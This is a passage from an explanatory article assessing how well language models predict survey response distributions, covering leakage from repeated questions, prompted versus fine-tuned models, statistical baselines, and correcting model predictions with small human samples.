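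Bafna and colleagues had set aside six more questions, on problems with transport, because they resembled questions from 2025. The wording turned out to be identical. The 2025 answers were in the prompts, and every simulated resident with a valid 2025 answer repeated it exactly. Real opinion had barely changed, so the copied answers were almost perfect. Adding these six questions to the 22 raises the correlation for average answers from 0.71 to 0.86. This increase directly measures how much leakage can inflate a score when about a fifth of the test questions are repeats.

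Copying old answers can also fail. One of the 22 questions, which asked whether residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, turned out to be in the 2025 survey too. The simulated residents again repeated their 2025 answers, which gave 64%, but the 2026 figure was 38%.

In a pilot on 32 questions from the 2024 survey, GPT-4.1's predictions had correlations of 0.76 for average answers and 0.52 for variance. In the registered test on the 2026 questions, these fell to 0.71 and 0.31. The small drop for averages suggests that memory contributed little to the pilot result. The larger drop for variance could also be because Bafna and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for doing best of seven models in the pilot, and the top model in such a comparison usually does worse the next time.

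Bafna and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is mostly unnecessary for ranking draft questions. That may be true for a strong model that already has 258 answers from each person. Their result is weak evidence against training on response distributions, because their training set of 85 people's answers to about 30 questions is much smaller than SubPOP, which covers 3,229 questions and 22 groups. No one has yet registered predictions from a model trained on response distributions and then scored them against a new survey.

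### What a clean test would cost

Researchers could close most of these routes with data they already have.

1. Train Llama-2-7B on SubPOP's waves up to 121 and test it on waves 124 to 131. Pew ran the test waves in 2023, after the model's pre-training data ends, so this stops the model from reading the results and makes the test run forwards in time. It leaves 2,573 questions for training and 656 for testing. Going by the scaling trend that Suh and colleagues found, losing a fifth of the training data should increase the error by only about 2%.

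2. Compare each test question with the five most similar training questions, and have a person label it as a repeat, an item from a familiar battery or a new question. This means reading about 3,300 pairs, perhaps a few days' work. Scoring the three kinds separately is better than deleting the repeats, because a pollster who wants to update a trend question really does have the earlier results.

3. Divide the panel members into two halves, calculate the training shares from one half and the test shares from the other. Pew's files identify respondents by number, so this needs no new data. It makes the figures noisier, since halving a sample increases its sampling error by about 41%. For Muslims on OpinionQA, the resampling baseline would rise from about 0.09 to 0.13.

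4. Test the model on another institution's questions as well, and repeat the test with the answer scales reversed. This shows how much of the score depends on house style. The cost is mainly in preparing the second survey, as Suh and colleagues did with 133 questions.

5. For newer models, whose pre-training data may include the test surveys, add the quiz with real and altered percentages. The quiz itself takes only a few hundred prompts, but the control questions have to come from a survey published after the model's training data ends.

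Registering predictions before fieldwork is the only step that takes months, although it can use a survey a pollster already plans to run. It also needs about 100 new questions to narrow the interval around a correlation of 0.7 to roughly 0.6–0.8. The 2026 Baltimore survey had nine completely new questions. At that rate it would take eleven years to supply enough, so several pollsters would have to register predictions together.

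## What does fine-tuning add over prompting, statistics and a small human sample?

Suh and colleagues measured the benefit of fine-tuning on SubPOP by comparison with models from 2023 and 2024 that had not been fine-tuned on it. They mostly took those models' predictions from the probabilities assigned to each answer letter. Pollsters now have stronger alternatives, since they can ask a newer chatbot to write out the percentages, apply ordinary statistics to old answers, or interview a few hundred people.

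### Asking a newer model for the percentages

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They chose 84 policy questions and 20 groups defined by combinations of ideology, gender and race, such as very conservative non-white women. For each of the 1,680 question-group pairs, they prompted GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 20 times to choose an answer as a member of the group. They also prompted it to give the group's whole response distribution in a single reply.

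The written distribution was closer to the real one than the simulated individuals' answers were for 77% of the pairs, and its Wasserstein distance was 0.107 lower on average. The simulated individuals' answers varied far too little, with a standard deviation averaging 0.423 below the human figure, while that of the written distributions averaged 0.042 above it. GPT-4o mini's training data ends seven months after the survey's release, so memorisation may have helped, though it could have done so with both kinds of prompt.

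*When Synthetic Users Fail* tests four newer models in a similar way, on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. Each prompt describes one real respondent, using traits such as age, education and (for Americans) political views. In one version the model gives that person's answer, and in the other it gives the probability of each answer. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pooled predictions and the real answers of the whole population, so lower is better.

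| Model | General Social Survey, single answer | General Social Survey, distribution | World Values Survey, single answer | World Values Survey, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

On the General Social Survey, asking for a distribution reduced the divergence from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. The newspaper prediction that swaps the top two answers has a divergence of 0.010 with base-2 logarithms, so the predictions made this way are good for the population as a whole. But the small models often failed to produce a usable distribution. On the World Values Survey, 85% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 40% of Haiku's were invalid and were excluded from the scores.

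A good score for the whole population can hide errors about groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On the General Social Survey, when Sonnet gave single answers, the typical gap between the most and least favourable groups was 2.3 times the real one. Sonnet also got the most favourable group wrong in half of the comparisons.

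Some of this exaggeration comes from asking the model for a single answer, which hides disagreement within groups. But Sonnet's predictions still overstated the importance of demographic traits when the prompt asked for a distribution. Cao and colleagues' trained models had the opposite problem, with predictions that varied too little between countries. A pollster comparing groups would need to know which error is worse, but nobody has measured both on the same questions.

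### The missing comparison

These results don't show whether a current chatbot beats a model trained on response distributions, because neither study included a trained model. Comparing scores across papers doesn't settle it either. The best average score in Cao and colleagues' tests was 0.826, which implies an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.174 for their trained model. That would be worse than the back-to-front newspaper prediction, so their software probably returned the square root of the divergence, in which case the divergence itself is about 0.030. The prompted models' divergences on the same survey were 0.037–0.046, which is far better than 0.174 but slightly worse than 0.030. The prompted models also had the easier task, because errors for different countries can cancel when the answers are pooled.

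Cao and colleagues provide the closest thing to a fair comparison. On new questions, an older model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, did nearly as well when prompted to write out percentages as it did after fine-tuning. A better prompt may therefore achieve much of the improvement that fine-tuning makes over using the model's probabilities for the answer letters.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compares SubPOP training with prompting on later Pew questions. The study simulated individual respondents with four small models and compared the average simulated answer with the real average. On a question about people's standard of living compared with their parents', the error was 45% of the real average after SubPOP training and 48% with demographic prompting. On a question about how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major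 cases, the errors were 33% and 31%, respectively.

This suggests that SubPOP training has no advantage, but the test is a poor one. An error of 45% is 1.4 points on the six-point scale for living standards. A normalised Wasserstein distance of about 0.1, typical of Suh and colleagues' tests, would put the average off by at most half a point. The prompts described people by 25 traits, whereas SubPOP's prompts contain one, and the models gave sampled answers instead of probabilities. Krsteski and colleagues also coded "not sure" as 6, one step beyond "much worse", so a model that misjudged how many people are unsure would get the average badly wrong.

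The figures for the Supreme Court question may also contain a mistake. The paper reports an error of 62% for its baseline of random responses, but uniform guesses on the question's four-point scale would average 2.5, which is 30% below the real average of 3.57.

A proper comparison would take only about 10,900 prompts. Someone could ask a current model to write each of the 22 groups' response distributions for each of the 494 contentious OpinionQA questions, then score them as Suh and colleagues did. To rule out memorisation, they would also need a survey newer than the model's training data. Until such a comparison is done, SubPOP's advantage over prompting is established only for the models and prompts in the original tests.

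### Predicting without a language model

A simpler method is to look up how similar people answered the same question. *When Synthetic Users Fail* builds such a lookup table from half of the respondents and tests it on the other half. For Americans, the table uses the answers of people with the same education, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people match, it uses only education and race, and if that group is also too small, it uses everyone's answers.

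No language model predicted individuals' answers better than this table. On the General Social Survey, the table and the best model, Sonnet, were both right 58.9% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8% right, about 11 percentage points more than Sonnet. The smaller Llama did worse than the table on both surveys.

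Accuracy understates how well the models predict distributions. Log-loss, the cross-entropy on people's real answers, is a better measure because a difference in log-loss equals a difference in KL divergence. On the General Social Survey, Sonnet's log-loss was 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the table. On the World Values Survey, it was 1.88, compared with 1.85. The gap of 0.03 nats on each survey is about equal to the KL divergence for the newspaper prediction that swaps the top two answers.

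The table also used roughly 4,300 real answers to each American question and 45,000 to each international one, which a pollster with a new question would not have. The models came within 0.03 nats of it without those answers, which is a respectable result, although their training data may have included published results for such old questions. A language model adds little when a pollster already has thousands of recent answers to a question, but the table can't be used for a question nobody has asked.

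Matrix models fill in missing answers by finding patterns across a survey. They give respondent i a list of numbers uᵢ and question j a list vⱼ, and predict the answer from the dot product uᵢ·vⱼ. Two people who agreed on 50 questions get similar lists, so one person's answer to the next question helps predict the other's. Graph models represent people, questions and sometimes traits as points in a network, with known answers as links, and predict the missing links. Both methods normally learn about a question from its answers, so they need a language model to process the wording of a new question, as in Kim and Lee's system.

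Nearest-neighbour methods start from the wording. They convert the new question into an embedding, find the k most similar old questions and average the group's answers to them:

predicted distribution = Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ

where hⱼ is the group's response distribution on old question j and sⱼ is its similarity to the new one. With equal weights, this is a plain average of similar past questions. Cao and colleagues tried nearest neighbours and report that the method generally did worse than fine-tuning.

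Copying answers from similar old questions fails when the archive contains nothing suitable. The old questions need the same answer scale, and similar wording doesn't guarantee similar opinions. "Should taxes on petrol rise?" and "Should taxes on petrol fall?" have nearly the same embedding but should get opposite answers. Copying can work very well within a familiar set of questions, but it did poorly at ranking the average answers in Baltimore.

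| Method | What it needs | Can it predict a wholly new question? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table or regression | Earlier answers to the same question | No |
| Matrix or graph model | Many people's answers to many questions | Only if it also uses the question's wording |
| Nearest neighbours | An archive of questions with matching scales | Yes, if a past question is close enough |
| Prompted language model | A description of the group | Yes |
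| Fine-tuned language model | An archive for training, then a description of the group | Yes |

Suh and colleagues already found the five SubPOP questions most similar to each test question to use as examples in prompts. Averaging the answers to those five would take only a few lines of code, and would show how much of the trained model's success is possible without fine-tuning.

### How many people is a prediction worth?

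On OpinionQA, the error of the best SubPOP model, Llama-3-70B, was roughly what you would get from asking 18 people. Its average distance from the survey figures was 0.094. Removing sampling error by the method used earlier for small groups leaves a model error of about √(0.094² − 0.031²) = 0.089. That equals the resampling baseline for Muslims, about 18 of whom answered a typical Pew wave.

The fine-tuned model predicts a group's opinions about as accurately as a random sample of 18 of its members, up from 8 before fine-tuning. This is a real improvement, but 18 people is still a tiny sample. A national poll of 400 would include about 264 white respondents and predict white people's opinions far better than the model does.

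The same poll would include only about three Muslims. Even the smaller Llama-2-7B, with an estimated error of 0.132 for Muslims, is about as accurate as a sample of eight. Fine-tuned models are therefore most useful for small groups that are hard to sample and for early drafts with hundreds of questions, where even 18 interviews per question would be too many.

### Correcting a model with human answers

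A pollster who can afford a few hundred interviews can combine them with a model's predictions through rectification, which uses the interviews to estimate the model's error and subtract it. The usual method, prediction-powered inference, needs a model that predicts each person's answer from their traits, and a large file, such as census records, that lists the traits of many people who were not interviewed.

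Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of older Americans trust their local newspaper at least a fair amount. The model's predictions for 50,000 older people in a census file average 55%. The pollster also interviews 200 older people, and 69% of them trust their newspaper that much. The model's predictions for those 200 average 54%, which is 15 points too low. Adding 15 points to the census average gives a corrected estimate of 70%.

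The interviews alone gave 69%, so the model has changed the result by one point. It did so because its predictions suggest that the 200 people are slightly less trusting than older Americans in general. Rearranging the calculation makes this clearer:

corrected estimate = ȳ + λ(F_N − F_n)

Here ȳ is the average human answer, F_n is the average prediction for the people interviewed and F_N is the average prediction for the large file. The weight λ controls how much the model's predictions affect the estimate. With λ = 1 the estimate is 69 + (55 − 54) = 70%, with λ = 0.5 it is 69.5%, and with λ = 0 the model has no effect.

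The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the predictions and people's real answers. If the file is very large and λ has its best value, Cov(y, f) / Var(f), the variance of the estimate is

Var(y)(1 − ρ²) / n

compared with Var(y)/n for n interviews alone. The interviews are then worth n/(1 − ρ²) people. A correlation of 0.32 gives ρ² = 0.10 and makes 200 interviews worth 222. Adding more simulated people doesn't raise that limit.

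If a model makes the same prediction for everyone aged 65 and over, F_N and F_n are equal, so the correction in the formula cancels the prediction. Even a perfect prediction of the group's opinion would then add nothing to the estimate. The pollster benefits only if the predictions differ within the group, for example by education and party.

Another way to use a group prediction is to average it with the poll, weighting each by its reliability. If the prediction is as accurate as a poll of 18 people, adding it to 300 interviews gives the precision of about 318 interviews. But this assumes that the model's error is as small on the new question as it was on old ones, which rectification does not assume.

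### What the correction gained in practice

Krsteski and colleagues corrected each kind of simulation with 100 human answers. Their three tasks were the two Pew questions and an estimate of Americans' average daily calorie intake from a national nutrition survey. The table shows averages across the three tasks. The last column is the gain in effective sample size, which is how many more interviews would give the same precision.

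| Source of the simulated answers | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on earlier answers from the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Model trained on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Prompt with demographic traits | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Prompt with traits and a description based on past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

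The gains for SubPOP and for prompting with traits are averages calculated from the three results in the paper, which itself reports 1.3% and 4.0%. SubPOP's large error before correction comes mostly from the calorie task, where it was 181%. That error is weak evidence about opinion surveys, since training on SubPOP doesn't teach a model to estimate calories.

Most of the fall in error comes from the 100 people interviewed. The average λ, the weight given to the simulations, was 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to plain human averages. If answers on the six-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.3, 100 interviews alone would miss the average by about 3%. The gain in effective sample size better measures the model's contribution, and for SubPOP it is equivalent to fewer than two extra interviews. Giving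 the simulations full weight (λ = 1) was worse than ignoring them, and on average was equivalent to losing 32–43 of the 100 interviews.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on many more questions, 37 from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey, with more than three million census records for each. It compared prompted language models with statistical models trained on earlier waves or on other respondents in the same wave.

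| Source of predictions | Gain for opinion questions | Gain for health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, earlier waves | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Statistical model, same wave | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

A gain of 2.8% is equivalent to about 100 extra interviews in a survey the size of the General Social Survey, which had 3,544 respondents, but only eight in a poll of 300. Gains on some questions were much larger than average. With statistical models, they were 21–23% for the opinion questions that improved most, including marijuana legalisation, and about a third for self-rated health.

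Wei and Zhu also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-14B, on earlier waves of both surveys. A prompted version of GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini was the best language model in each survey, so fine-tuning evidently didn't produce the largest gain. But Qwen3-14B was trained on individual answers rather than response distributions, and its output was a single sampled answer.

Sampling answers may have removed much of the potential gain from all the language models. Suppose a model assigns each person the correct probability of "yes", and these probabilities explain 10% of the variation in answers. Using the probabilities as predictions gives a correlation of 0.32 and a gain of 11%. Drawing one answer at random from each probability lowers the correlation to 0.10 and the gain to 1%. A model trained to output probabilities avoids this loss, so it might do better than the published results. Nobody has tested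 one this way on a large set of opinion questions.

The case for language models is stronger when a question is new, because a pollster who has just started interviewing has few answers to train a statistical model on. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers. A statistical model reached 0.33 when trained on 100 answers, needed about 1,000 to match GPT-5-mini, and reached 0.49 with 5,000. These results come from one question, which was unusually predictable.

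### Dividing the answers between training and correction

The same answers can't be used both to train a model and to correct its predictions in the ordinary way. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show the problem in *Beyond the Mean*, using a 2020 South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims, mostly about COVID-19. They took 74 respondents as a pilot sample and tried to predict the answers of the other 1,392.

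After fine-tuning on the pilot, Qwen3-8B wrote answers that rated the false claims 1.57 on average, while the real average was 2.04. Correcting this estimate with the same 74 people moved it only to 1.58. A model that has memorised the pilot answers appears to make no errors on them, so there is nothing to subtract. In the formula, F_n equals ȳ and λ equals 1, which leaves only F_N, the uncorrected prediction.

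The correction worked on the prompted models, which had not been trained on the pilot, but it didn't always make their estimates more accurate. Their estimates for the false claims ranged from 1.77 to 2.06 before correction and from 2.11 to 2.12 afterwards. This narrow range suggests that the corrected estimates mostly reflect the pilot, whose own average was probably a little too high. The estimate from the prompt that included five people's answers and covered one claim at a time was almost exactly right before correction and less accurate afterwards.

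Fine-tuning on 74 people could still be worthwhile for other purposes. Choi and colleagues trained a second version that chose among the answer options with a classifier instead of writing text. They scored each person's ability to tell true claims from false ones and compared the distribution of these scores with the real one. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions was 0.17 for the classifier, 0.23 for the best prompt and 0.63 for the fine-tuned model that wrote its answers, so the form of the output mattered more than whether the model was fine-tuned.

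Krsteski and colleagues tested different ways to divide 1,000 human answers on the calorie survey between training and correction. Using 200 for training and 800 for correction gave the lowest error. Using 800 for training gave the largest gains in precision, but the gains were very uncertain and the error was larger. They recommend keeping 60–80% of the answers for correction and say the best division will vary with the data and budget.

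The variance formula shows why correction should usually get most of the answers. If a pollster uses m of n answers for training, only n − m remain for correction. Training then pays off only if

(1 − ρ²_after) / (1 − ρ²_before) < 1 − m/n

Suppose the untrained model's predictions explain 10% of the variation in answers. Training on 200 of 1,000 new answers leaves only 800 for correcting the predictions, so the estimate becomes more precise only if training raises that 10% to more than 28%. Few opinion questions are that predictable from demographic traits. Training on SubPOP avoids this tradeoff because it uses old surveys and leaves all the new answers for correction.

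Cross-fitting lets a pollster use every answer twice. The pollster divides the answers into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been predicted, so no model makes predictions for people it was trained on. Wei and Zhu used cross-fitting for their same-wave statistical models. With a language model, this takes five training runs instead of one, and the usual confidence intervals also require the five models to make sufficiently similar predictions.

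### What the correction guarantees

If the people interviewed are a random sample of the population, or survey weights adjust for how they differ from it, the corrected average approaches the true average as the sample grows. This holds even if the model is badly biased, provided it was not trained on the answers used to correct it. The large file must also describe the same population and record traits the same way the interviews do. With a well-chosen λ and a large enough sample, the estimate should be at least as precise as one from the interviews alone.

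The weights are essential to the correction. Wei and Zhu treated the whole 2017 health survey as a population and repeatedly drew 10% samples from it. With the correct weights, the largest bias for any question was 0.006 standard deviations. Without them it was 0.104, larger than the 0.049 from the statistical model's uncorrected predictions.

An accurate national figure doesn't guarantee accurate figures for groups. Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the calorie estimates and then checked seven groups. The error fell for six, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Correcting each group separately would solve this only for groups with enough interviews, so it helps least with small groups, where a model is most useful. The correction also leaves the simulated answers unchanged, so it doesn't improve the answers to any other question the simulated people are asked.

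These studies corrected averages, but the method can also correct a response distribution by treating each answer option as a separate yes-or-no question. The corrected shares still add up to 100% if every option has the same λ, but they may not if λ differs between options, and a rare answer can end up with a share below zero.

Rectification also treats the human answers as the truth. If refusals bias the sample in ways survey weighting can't fix, the correction will move even an accurate prediction towards the opinions of those who agreed to take part.
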